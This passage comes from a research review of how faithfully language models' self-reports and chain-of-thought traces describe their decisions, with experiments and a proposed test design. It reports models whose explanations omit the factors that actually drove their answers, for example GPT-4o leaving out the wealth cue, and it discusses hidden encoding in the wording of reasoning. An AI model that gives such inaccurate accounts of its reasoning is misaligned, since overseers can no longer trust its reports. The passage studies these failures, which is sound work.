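### Models trained on hidden weights

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They gave each of 100 characters one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. A character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as a vacuum's suction power, noise and hose reach. For each character, the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and +100, so one character might want strong suction and another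 weak.

They then *fine-tuned* the models, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The examples were 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, and showed only the two options and the one the character preferred. The weights themselves never appeared. To find out what the models had learned, the researchers had them make 50 new choices for each character and fitted a logistic regression, the form of regression used for either-or choices:

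log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + w₁d₁ + … + w₅d₅

Here *p* is the probability that the model picks option A, each *d* is the difference between the options on one attribute divided by that attribute's range, and each *w* is the measured weight. The measured weights correlated with the hidden ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had largely adopted the characters' preferences.

For the reports, the researchers showed the models similar choices but told them to answer only with five numbers from −100 to 100, stating how heavily they believed they had weighted each attribute. The researchers repeated this ten times per character and averaged the answers. Every question started a new conversation, so a model couldn't infer its weights from its earlier choices. The reports correlated with the measured weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

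Common sense can't explain these results, because the weights were random and can't be guessed from what people usually want in a condo. When the researchers put the same questions to the original models, before fine-tuning, the answers were almost unrelated to the fine-tuned models' weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01). The original models served as the informed outsiders that studies of people need for comparison.

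Next, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report better, using the hidden weights of 50 characters as examples of correct reports. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The weights were random, so the models couldn't have worked out one half's weights from the other's. They must already have had information about the test characters that their first reports didn't convey. Reilly and Doherty suspected the same of people who did poorly when they had to describe their policies in numbers.

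The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. The models chose a cereal for Jean Valjean, for instance, according to their own assumptions about him. The correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This test is closer to ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because common sense can guide both the choice and the report. A different model might therefore have guessed the weights just as well.

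Plunkett and colleagues compare their trained models with the people in Morris and colleagues' study, whose stated and measured weights for homes correlated at about 0.80. But reports can correlate highly with measured weights without getting their sizes right. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, a report that gave each one the correct sign but the same size, say +50 or −50, would correlate with them at 0.87. The models' reports may also reflect the sizes, but the correlations alone don't show this. Comparing stated and measured sizes with the signs removed would show whether they do.

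The models answered with a single letter when choosing and with five numbers when reporting, and wrote no chain of thought in either case. The results therefore show what a model can report when asked separately, not what it will write on its own before a decision. Plunkett and colleagues draw this distinction and suggest adapting their method to reasoning traces.

### Where accurate reports come from

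A report can be accurate without the model having examined how it decides. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on information inside the model that the prompt doesn't supply (*privileged access*). It must also come from an internal representation of the model's own processing, not merely from that processing.

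Singh and colleagues' experiments show how easily other studies can mislead. In one such study, models had learned to predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could predict the labels equally well from the input words alone. In another, researchers added a concept directly to a model's activations and asked whether the model detected any tampering. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept, without changing its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported tampering in this condition too, so their correct reports may have reflected a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

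They consider *Self-Interpretability* the most carefully controlled positive result in this field and accept that it controls well for the first condition, but the second remains open. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may also have stored a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings", which the model later retrieves when asked. The original study allows for this possibility. A stored fact can be true, but it could become outdated if later training changed the model's choices without changing the fact.

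In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on models whose internals they could examine. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on the choices of 100 characters, but never trained them to report weights. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report the new weights accurately. The weights reported by the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their measured weights, and the researchers can't fully explain why.

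In a longer run, the largest model learned to choose accurately well before it learned to report its weights accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its measured weights correlated with the hidden ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its measured weights at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. Good decisions therefore don't show that the accompanying reports are accurate.

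To see what had changed, the researchers compared the parts of the network that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character, with one model in each pair starting from the early version of the 32-billion-parameter model and the other from the late version. The similarity between the two sets of parts averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means that both tasks relied on the same parts in the same proportions. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on the same layer. In the inaccurate ones, the layer that mattered most for choosing came 11 layers after the one that mattered most for reporting, perhaps too late for its output to be used in reporting.

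This is evidence that the accurate reports and the choices had a common source, so the reports are less likely to be lucky guesses. It doesn't meet the second condition of Singh and colleagues, because two tasks can share a source without the model representing its own processing. That condition isn't necessary for someone who only wants to know which attributes drove a choice. The method also can't yet be used to certify an individual model, because the two groups' scores overlapped.

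In a check more directly relevant to chains of thought, Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering. Its reports then stayed comparatively accurate throughout training, even at the stage when its immediate reports were poor. They ran this check on only one model, but it suggests that a few lines of reasoning may help a model retrieve what it can't report immediately.

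### Reasons given with the decision

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked models to give a choice and the reason for it in the same answer. In one task, models chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. They had to answer with a letter and the attribute that had mattered most, such as "B. Safety." The study also included choices about public policy and software, and it tested four model families, each with and without extended thinking.

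For each model and topic, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 responses. On new problems, the regressions correctly predicted 80.4 percent of the models' choices. In 61 percent of cases, the model named the attribute that, according to the regression, most supported the predicted choice.

The highest match rate that sensible answers could have reached was about 80 percent, because in the fifth of cases where the regression predicted the wrong choice, its main attribute favored the option the model had rejected. Each option was better than its rival on only one to three attributes. If those three counts were equally common, picking at random among the chosen option's advantages would have matched roughly half the time. The models' reasons therefore carried some information about their choices, but less than one might infer from the 61 percent figure.

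Extended thinking raised agreement on every topic for three of the four model families. GPT-5-mini reached 85 percent on public policy, close to its ceiling of 89 percent. For the fourth, Ministral-3-14B, thinking lowered agreement and made the model's choices harder to predict.

To test for overclaiming, Freedman and Toni replaced durability in two versions of the drug task with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border. The models named these attributes as most important in only 0.3 and 0.2 percent of cases. That is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass, because nobody would give symmetrical packaging as the main reason for choosing a drug.

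Of these studies, Matton and colleagues' came closest to testing a reasoning trace, because they prompted models to reason before answering. They used another language model to list the concepts in a question, such as a patient's vital signs, and to rewrite the question with one concept removed or replaced. They sampled 50 responses to each version and calculated two numbers for each concept.

The first is the *causal concept effect*, which measures how far the model's answers move when the concept changes:

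effect = sum over answers of q × ln(q ÷ p)

For each possible answer, *p* is its probability with the original question and *q* is its probability with the altered one. If there are several altered versions, the effect is averaged across them. For example, if a model chooses one treatment 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent, and the change makes it choose each half the time, the effect is 0.22. If the probabilities stay the same, it is 0. The second number is the *explanation-implied effect*, the share of responses whose explanation implies that the concept influenced the answer. Faithfulness for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across its concepts.

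One of their medical exam questions described a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was overweight and refused food. The model had to choose a long-term treatment. These are three of the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Concept | Causal effect | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival ("alert and oriented") | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
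| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

The concept with the largest effect never appeared as a reason, while two with much smaller effects almost always did. A normal finding such as "alert and oriented" is easy to leave out of an explanation, even if the answer would change without it. The faithfulness score for this question was −0.27, though the 90 percent interval ran from −0.75 to 0.22.

Across 30 medical questions, the scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 30 questions designed to reveal social bias, they were 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62. In the second set, both GPT models regularly cited what the people in the question were doing and left out their social identity, regardless of how much either affected the answers. One question asked which of two volunteers, a rich man or a low-income man, was incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned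 the men's wealth, which had an effect of 0.64 on its answers, but always mentioned their tasks, which had an effect of 0.03. As in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, the explanations gave reasons that sound proper.

These scores measure something different from the Plymouth doctors' 0.66, although they look comparable. The implied effect measures how often an explanation cites a concept, not how much influence it assigns to it, so a trace that described age as decisive would count the same as one that described it as a minor consideration. Neither number has a direction, so a trace could also describe age as favoring a treatment when it counted against it, without lowering the score.

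### Studies that use the lens model

Researchers have also begun to apply Brunswik's lens model to language models. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) used it to test whether models decide as an organization does. They took 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, coded each case with 45 yes/no cues, and had ten models decide the same cases. They fitted the same kind of regression to the court and to each model, and compared each model's weights with the court's on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same proportions). The scores ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini.

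This comparison is between two measured policies, so it doesn't test self-insight. A second experiment, on German consumer credit decisions, came closer because the researchers also examined the models' own ratings of each cue's importance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the importance of foreign-worker status "high" in 56.8 percent of cases. Weller and Barkett see a mismatch between such ratings and their fitted weights, which indicate that the models relied less on protected attributes like this one than the bank had.

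For this model and cue, the mismatch is less clear. Without guidance, Claude gave foreign-worker status a 0.15 share of its weights, slightly above the bank's 0.13. The share fell to 0.03 when the prompt described the bank's policy. The labels clearly conflict only with the second figure. Stated and measured weights have to come from the same condition, because changing the prompt can change how the model weighs cues. Weller and Barkett propose a fuller test for future work, in which a scoring model would record which cues each trace presents as influential and researchers would compare those records with the fitted weights.

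Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, splits the judge's side of the lens into two stages. A model first encodes a text as internal activations and then reads an answer out of them, and information can be lost at the second stage. Laubrock asked six open-weight models and their further-trained versions whether German texts were written by humans or by AI. Probes trained on the activations separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and often tended toward the wrong label. A model can therefore encode a cue without using it properly in its answer.

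*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) measured how much 13 models relied on each cue by changing that cue and holding the others fixed. Models that could identify the same piece of evidence relied on it to very different degrees. A trace that correctly describes a cue, such as a source's poor record, therefore shows only that the model registered the cue.

### Weights from answer probabilities

Researchers can read the probability of each answer from many language models. Atkinson and colleagues point out that an answer with a probability of 98 percent is stronger evidence of the model's preferences than one with 52 percent, so they fitted their regressions to probabilities and needed only 16 choices per character.

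*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) used this approach to measure how context changes a model's weights. Twelve models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a chef's knife. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine replacement. For the ten models with available probabilities, the paper regressed the log odds of choosing the premium version on price, quality and context, with interaction terms to test whether context changed the influence of price or quality.

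On average, models chose the premium product more than twice as often in the indulgent context. The researchers were testing a theory that people in such a context care less about price and more about quality, but only 26 percent of the model-context combinations showed both changes. Even when a context shifts a model's choices as it would a person's, it may change the model's weights differently, so an explanation borrowed from human psychology ("it was a treat, so I cared less about the price") could easily be wrong.

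Answer probabilities are less useful once a model has written a trace. If the last line of the trace recommends the drug, the probability of answering "yes" will be close to 100 percent, no matter how likely the model was to write that line. To measure how a cue affects decisions made through reasoning, researchers have to generate many complete traces and count the answers.

### A design for reasoning traces

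No study described so far has every part of a good test of traces, but the parts exist. Suppose we want to test whether a model's traces accurately state why it recommends a cholesterol-lowering drug.

1. *Cross the cues.* Choose six yes/no facts, such as diabetes, smoking and family history, and write all 64 combinations as patients. Vary the order of the facts, as Freedman and Toni did, so that position doesn't pass for importance.
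2. *Include inert cues.* At least two of the six should be facts that sound medically relevant but made no difference in a pilot run. Confirm in the main run that they really have no effect, since a pilot will pick out some facts by luck.
3. *Sample repeatedly.* Generate 50 traces per patient, 3,200 in all. Each fact is then present in 1,600 and absent in 1,600, which gives a margin of error of at most about 3.5 percentage points on its average effect.
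4. *Code the traces.* For every trace and fact, a judge who doesn't know the measured weights records whether the trace gives the fact as a reason for the drug, gives it as a reason against, mentions it without giving it a role, or leaves it out. People should check a sample of these codes.
5. *Use more than one index of importance.* Calculate each fact's average effect in percentage points and its share of the variance, and also measure what happens when the fact is deleted instead of reversed. A conclusion that holds on only one index is about the index.
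6. *Keep held-out cases.* Fit the equation to 48 of the patients and predict the other 16. With 50 runs each, a patient's observed rate of recommendation can itself be off by up to 14 points, so even a perfect equation won't match it exactly.

Researchers might decide in advance to count a fact as influential if its effect is at least 10 points and as not influential if its effect is reliably below 5 points, and to exclude the facts in between. They can then report how often traces omit influential facts and how often they cite facts that were not influential.

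To test the model's general statements too, researchers can ask it in a new conversation how many percentage points diabetes adds to the chance of a recommendation, then compare the answer with the average effect measured across patients. A trace concerns a single patient, and 50 runs with a fact and 50 without it give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points for that patient. Researchers should therefore pick a few patients and run each version about 1,000 times. They should also have a second model explain the first model's decisions without seeing its traces. If those explanations are as accurate as the traces, the traces add nothing that an outsider couldn't have supplied.

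### Where a weighted sum misleads

A weighted sum can describe some models very well. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) randomized the attributes of job candidates and found that a weighted sum explained 90 percent of the variance in Gemini 2.0's scores. That is a much better fit than is typical for people. But the remaining 10 percent may include the cases where a trace is more accurate than the equation.

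Rules with exceptions are one problem. Imagine that a model recommends the drug 90 percent of the time when cholesterol is high and the patient has never reacted badly to it, and 10 percent of the time otherwise:

| | No earlier reaction | Earlier bad reaction |
|---|---|---|
| High cholesterol | 90% | 10% |
| Low cholesterol | 10% | 10% |

On average, high cholesterol adds 40 points and an earlier reaction subtracts 40. For a patient with low cholesterol and an earlier reaction, the only reason in the trace is that the cholesterol is too low to justify the drug. By the average weights, the trace omits a major cue, the reaction. If we change one fact at a time, the trace instead seems to overstate the role of cholesterol, because raising this patient's cholesterol leaves the rate at 10 percent. Yet either fact was enough to rule out the drug, and the trace correctly gave one of them. Finding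 this out requires changing both facts together, which a crossed design does. Matton and colleagues, who changed one concept at a time, acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several together.

The size of a cue's effect can also depend on how undecided the model is. A cue with a fixed weight in a logistic regression shifts the log odds by the same amount in every case, but Sun and colleagues found that context shifted the log odds most when the model had no clear preference without that context. A single weight per cue would therefore overstate the cue's influence in clear cases and understate it in close ones, which are probably the cases where people most want to read the reasoning.

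Repeated sampling adds a problem, because a model may not follow the same policy in every run. Suppose it decides by cholesterol alone in half of its runs and by diabetes alone in the other half, and each trace accurately identifies the fact used in that run. An equation fitted to all the runs would still give both facts substantial weight, so each trace would appear to omit one of them.

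## Do stated reasons help an observer predict the next decision?

Anyone who knows how a doctor decides should be able to predict what the doctor will do with the next patient. Researchers can therefore test a doctor's report of how they decide by using it to make predictions, instead of comparing its stated weights with measured ones. This also works for reports without weights, such as a model's written explanation.

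### From stated weights to predictions

To test a doctor's stated weights, researchers use them to compute a score for each held-out patient. They multiply each cue by its stated weight, with a minus sign if the doctor said it counted against the drug, and add up the results. Then they square the correlation between the scores and the doctor's actual ratings to get the share of the variance in the ratings that the stated weights explain. The scores and ratings can be on different scales, so giving the weights in points out of 100 doesn't affect the result.

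Researchers compare the result with two benchmarks. One is a regression equation fitted to the doctor's other ratings, which shows how well the same cues can predict that doctor's ratings. The other gives every cue equal weight, which requires knowing whether each cue raises or lowers the rating but not how much it matters. If the doctor knows something about the cues' relative importance, the doctor's stated weights should predict better than equal weights.

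The doctor in the three-cue example gave A, B and C 50, 30 and 20 points. These are the resulting scores for the eight patients:

| Patient has | Doctor's rating | Score from stated weights | Score from equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 75 | 100 | 3 |
| A and B | 75 | 80 | 2 |
| A and C | 65 | 70 | 2 |
| A only | 65 | 50 | 1 |
| B and C | 35 | 50 | 2 |
| B only | 35 | 30 | 1 |
| C only | 25 | 20 | 1 |
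| None | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The stated weights give the patient with only A the same score as the patient with B and C, although the doctor rates them 65 and 35. Equal weights put these two patients in the wrong order. Because the three cues are independent and each is present in half the patients, the variance explained depends only on the weights and the cues' real effects of 40, 10 and 0:

variance explained = (sum of weight × effect)² ÷ (sum of squared weights × sum of squared effects)

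The stated weights explain (50 × 40 + 30 × 10 + 20 × 0)² ÷ (3,800 × 1,700), or 82 percent, of the variance in the doctor's ratings. Equal weights explain 50² ÷ (3 × 1,700), or 49 percent. The fitted equation explains all of it, and would do so for held-out patients too, because this doctor is perfectly consistent. If the equation were fitted only to the patients with a single cue and the patient with none, it would predict the other four ratings exactly.

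The stated weights correlate with the real effects at above 0.99 but explain only 82 percent of the variance. Changing C's weight from 20 points to zero and keeping the other two would raise that to 92 percent, so C's weight accounts for about half of the loss. A doctor who said "I go only by A" would explain 94 percent, despite omitting B. The predictive test therefore penalizes overclaiming, which hint tests miss, but it can still give a high score to an explanation that omits a minor cue.

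### How well experts' reports predict

The rheumatologists whom Kirwan and colleagues studied in 1986 did poorly on this test, with equal weights predicting better than stated weights for 49 of the 89. Fisch and colleagues had asked Swiss GPs in 1981 to judge depression from eight cues and to show their weights as slices of a pie chart, and these doctors did much better than equal weights. Cook and Stewart's judges of student applications, in 1975, also did better than equal weights. Harries lists the average variance explained in each study:

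| Study | Cues | Stated weights | Equal weights | Fitted equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirwan and colleagues, arthritis | 10 | 39% | 41% | 73% |
| Fisch and colleagues, depression | 8 | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| Cook and Stewart, financial aid | 3 | 72–76% | not listed | 79–83% |
| Cook and Stewart, graduate school | 7 | 49–58% | not listed | 67–76% |

Spreading importance too evenly, the usual complaint about experts' reports, can't by itself explain the rheumatologists' result. A report with only that fault lies between the real weights and equal weights, so it should predict at least as well as equal weights. Unless chance explains the result, the 49 doctors must also have given points to the wrong cues. If the three-cue doctor had reversed the points, giving 20 to A, 30 to B and 50 to C, the report would have explained only 19 percent. But the averages of 39 and 41 percent are so close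 that many of the 49 doctors' reports may have predicted only slightly worse than equal weights.

The fitted equations do better than the experts' reports partly because they were scored on the same judgments they were fitted to. With ten cues and 50 judgments, a standard correction for this lowers the score of the rheumatologists' equations from 73 percent to about 66, which is still far higher than the score of their reports.

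Perhaps doctors know their policies but can't express them as weights. Kirwan and colleagues also interviewed four rheumatologists and turned what they said into rules. The rules explained 34 percent of the variance in these doctors' judgments, compared with 88 percent for fitted equations. As with Hoffman's counseling psychologist, though, the researchers may have lost something when they translated the doctors' words into a model.

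Cook and Stewart's results suggest that the form of the question matters less than one might expect. They asked for weights in seven ways, including dividing 100 points, comparing cues in pairs, and estimating how many times out of 50 each cue had been influential. The ranges in the table cover all seven. Every method came close to the fitted equation with three cues and fell clearly short with seven cues. The two tasks also differed in subject, so the number of cues may not fully explain the difference.

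A doctor's stated reasons can't perfectly predict inconsistent decisions. Rheumatologists' judgments of the same patients a year apart had a correlation of 0.70, so a doctor's earlier answers would explain only about half the variance in the later ones. Kirwan and Currey, in *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis*, found that the judgments predicted by these doctors' fitted policies were more stable, with a correlation of 0.83. The 39 percent of variance that stated weights explained in the 1986 study looks better compared with half than with a perfect score, although the two figures come from different groups of doctors.

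A colleague who hears a doctor's stated reasons may also predict the doctor's decisions better than an equation built from those reasons. Harries reports that people can communicate their policies satisfactorily to one another, citing a 1983 paper by Ekegren through a review by Brehmer and Brehmer, but gives no figures to compare with the percentages in the table. Harries suggests that people mainly pass on which facts to look at, and that the listener learns through practice how to combine them. If so, a speaker can communicate a policy successfully without knowing the weights, and stated weights may predict better than equal weights only because people know which cues they ignored.

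### Giving the explanation to another model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explanations by 18 language models helped other models predict what the explaining model would do. The 18 models came from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They answered yes-or-no questions based on seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or whether a car should swerve to spare one group of pedestrians and hit another.

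For most datasets, the researchers paired each question with a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. A second model, the predictor, received the first question, the tested model's answer and the new question. It predicted how the tested model would answer the new question, once without the tested model's explanation of its first answer and once with it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs and averaged the results over five predictors.

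Their measure, *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

With explanations, prediction accuracy for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 72.5 to 81.8 percent. That is 9.3 of a possible 27.5 percentage points, or an NSG of 34 percent. An NSG of 100 percent would mean that the explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative NSG would mean that they made it worse.

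All 18 models had positive scores, from 11 percent for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5 percent for Gemma 3 4B. Scores rose steadily with size in the Qwen family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Even predicting Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored only 78 percent on this scale, so the model's actual score of 36 percent was a little under half of what was possible.

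Mayne and colleagues designed NSG partly because they think hint tests are becoming less useful as newer models learn to ignore hints. Anthropic had stopped using such a test by the time it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. That worry seems overstated, since Dhoot and colleagues found newer models that still followed simple hints without mentioning them. But NSG has the advantage of covering the ordinary facts in a case instead of one planted cue.

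The averages combine very different scores. NSG was 43 percent for the diabetes questions and only 6 percent for the moral dilemmas, where several small models had negative scores. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and hit the men again, although an observer who believed its explanation would have predicted that the car would continue straight.

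After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading, although the count can include cases the predictors would have got wrong without the explanation. These failures were no more common than usual when a person's race, sex or age changed in the income questions. They were 1.8 times as common as usual when radiation therapy changed in the breast cancer questions, even though the degree of malignancy had more influence on the models' answers.

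Most of these results concern the explanations models give users. For the Qwen models, the researchers also tested reasoning traces, which helped predictors less than the explanations did. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so predictors had to find the deciding factors in much more text. The models had also been told to explain their answers only in the shorter version. A trace could therefore contain all the relevant information and still help less than a short summary in predicting the next decision.

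### When another model writes the explanation

A plausible explanation might help a predictor no matter who wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. This is the equivalent of asking an informed outsider in studies of people. The comparison used the top three models in each family:

| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's | Difference in points |
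|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(Rounding accounts for small discrepancies in the last column.)

A model's own explanation always helped more than another model's, and the difference was statistically reliable in every family. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave, but GPT-5.2 stressed the person's short time at the company, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. When the researchers changed the employee's education and lengthened their time at the company, the two models gave different answers. All five predictors were right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

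Still, explanations from a model that had no part in the decision produced about 88 to 95 percent of the gain. Predictors were already right about 72 percent of the time, so a model's own explanation added only about one more correct prediction per hundred, or less, beyond what the outside model's explanation added. That difference is evidence of some self-knowledge, but most of what made the explanations useful was also available to the outside model.

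The source of the small advantage is uncertain. In a summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that models may be able to examine their own reasoning, or may have learned facts about themselves in training. Access to their own reasoning traces could also help, but it can't be the only source, because the Gemma models aren't reasoning models and still had an advantage.

These outsiders also saw only one question and wrote a reason for one answer. An outsider who had studied a thousand of the model's earlier answers might have matched or beaten the model's own explanations. The study also doesn't test an equation fitted to the decision-maker's other decisions, and experts nearly always do worse than such an equation.

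### New cases built from the stated reasons

Pairs of cases drawn from a dataset often don't differ in the factors the model gave as its reasons. If a model says it based its decision on cholesterol and the new patient differs only in age and sex, predicting its next decision tests that claim only indirectly. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose choosing the new case based on the model's reasoning. Researchers would identify the factors described as decisive in the trace, change them in the question and run the model again. The trace passes if it explains why the answer changed or stayed the same.

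Suppose a model writes in its trace that it recommends a drug "because the patient's diabetes tips the balance." The researchers would then test the model on an otherwise identical patient without diabetes. If it recommends the drug just as often, the trace overstated the effect of diabetes. With this method, researchers don't have to guess in advance which cues a model will overstate.

However, changing only the stated factors would not reveal omissions. A trace could correctly name diabetes but omit the patient's sex, which had just as much influence. Researchers would need a second set of cases to test whether the answer stays the same when they change factors the trace doesn't mention. They would also have to allow for cases where either of two facts is enough to produce the answer, since removing only one wouldn't change it.

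Pres and colleagues propose the test in a position paper and don't report an experiment on it. They also suggest using it as a training goal, so that models learn to write reasoning that fits their behavior. A model trained this way could become consistent by describing its decisions more accurately or by changing its decisions to fit its descriptions. Changing the decisions might be welcome if the stated reasons are better than the real ones, but it would not make the model better at reporting a policy it already had. Pres and colleagues also warn that a model can satisfy a consistency test in unhelpful ways, for instance by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself.

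### A good prediction can rest on the wrong reason

A report may predict decisions well without describing what causes them. When A and C always occur together, as in the earlier variant of the three-cue example, "I go by C" predicts the ratings as well as "I go by A". An observer can distinguish the two reports by comparing cases that differ only in A or only in C.

An explanation can also help a predictor by how confident it sounds, whatever reasons it gives. In Mayne and colleagues' study, when the tested model had kept its answer, predictors without explanations wrongly expected a change 17 to 39 percent of the time. With explanations, they did so 12 to 20 percent of the time. The explanations could have produced some of this drop just by making the first answer sound firm. Similarly, a hesitant explanation might alert a predictor that a small difference could change the answer.

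Wang raises a general version of this objection about language models that explain human choices. One system could predict a choice from patterns in past behavior, and another could then write a convincing reason for it. Together they would score well on accuracy and plausibility without identifying why the person made that choice. Wang therefore argues that evidence supports an explanation only if a narrator, meaning a system that just supplies plausible reasons in this way, would fail the same test. The outsider models in Mayne and colleagues' experiment resemble such narrators, and they came close to passing the test used there.

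Their success doesn't mean the explanations were false. A model that reached the same answer may have done so for the same reasons, and its account would then be accurate for both models. Critics raised the same problem about Nisbett and Wilson's observers.

Conversely, a perfectly accurate report won't improve predictions if the observer already assumed what it says, as with the doctor who follows the textbook. The scores therefore depend on the observer. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the two strongest predictors were right 78 to 79 percent of the time without explanations and gained about 5 points from them. The three weaker ones started at 65 to 68 percent and gained 11 to 12. The stronger predictors had less room to improve, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, since they gained about a quarter of what was possible and the weaker ones about a third.

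A high or low NSG is therefore weak evidence of whether an explanation is faithful. A negative score is more informative because it means the explanation led observers to expect the wrong behavior, though they may have misread it. Researchers could learn more from the test by concentrating on cases where predictions based on the explanation differ from those of a well-informed outsider. If the predictions based on the explanation are more accurate in those cases, the explanation has conveyed something the outsider didn't know.

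The distinction between prediction and cause matters more when new cases differ from past ones. If a hospital's new patients are much like its previous ones, it can use a report that predicts the model's decisions well for the wrong reason. But the report will fail without warning if the hospital starts seeing patients in whom A and C no longer go together. Successful prediction also doesn't show that the written reasoning contributed to the decision. Mayne and colleagues deliberately ask only whether an explanation describes how the model decided, and they expect that models will increasingly reach answers internally and then write accurate explanations that played no part in producing those answers.

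## Does editing the reasoning text show what mattered?

Researchers can test whether a language model's written reasoning contributed to its decision by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the decision changes. They can delete a sentence from the trace, replace it with a false one, or have the model write the rest again a hundred times, none of which was possible with the Plymouth doctors' thoughts.

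### Cutting, corrupting and rewording a trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced several edits that researchers still use. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a model with 175 billion parameters, which wrote 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each.

In the *early answering* test, Lanham and colleagues cut each trace short, as Boppana and colleagues did, and repeated this after every sentence, having the model answer each time. If the early answer differs from the final one, something in the deleted text mattered. If it is the same, the model could reach its answer without the rest of the trace, but that doesn't make the trace false. A doctor who recognizes an illness immediately can still correctly describe the signs that led to the diagnosis, and Lanham and colleagues accept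 that reasoning written after the answer is settled may be faithful.

The *added mistakes* test resembles Jia and Mu's later experiment. Another model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to contain an error. In one question, 30 percent of people own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. When the 24 percent was changed to 20 in the reasoning, the tested model calculated 6 percent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 percent instead of the correct 7.2. A changed answer like this shows that the model used the altered sentence. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, as in Jia and Mu's results, because the model may have corrected the error.

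Both tests have the same score, which is roughly the share of altered traces that lead to a different answer, averaged over the possible positions of the cut or the error. These are the results for five of the eight sets:

| Questions | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy gained by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
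| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The two tests rank the sets almost identically, but the ranking is only weakly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On the logic questions, the reasoning text often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy.

For *paraphrasing*, a language model that hadn't seen the question reworded the beginning of the trace, and the original model continued from the new wording. In this test a stable answer is reassuring, because a change would suggest that the model had stored information in its exact wording, where a reader can't see it. Accuracy stayed about the same, which is evidence against a hidden code that improves answers. But accuracy would also stay the same if as many answers changed from wrong to right as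 from right to wrong.

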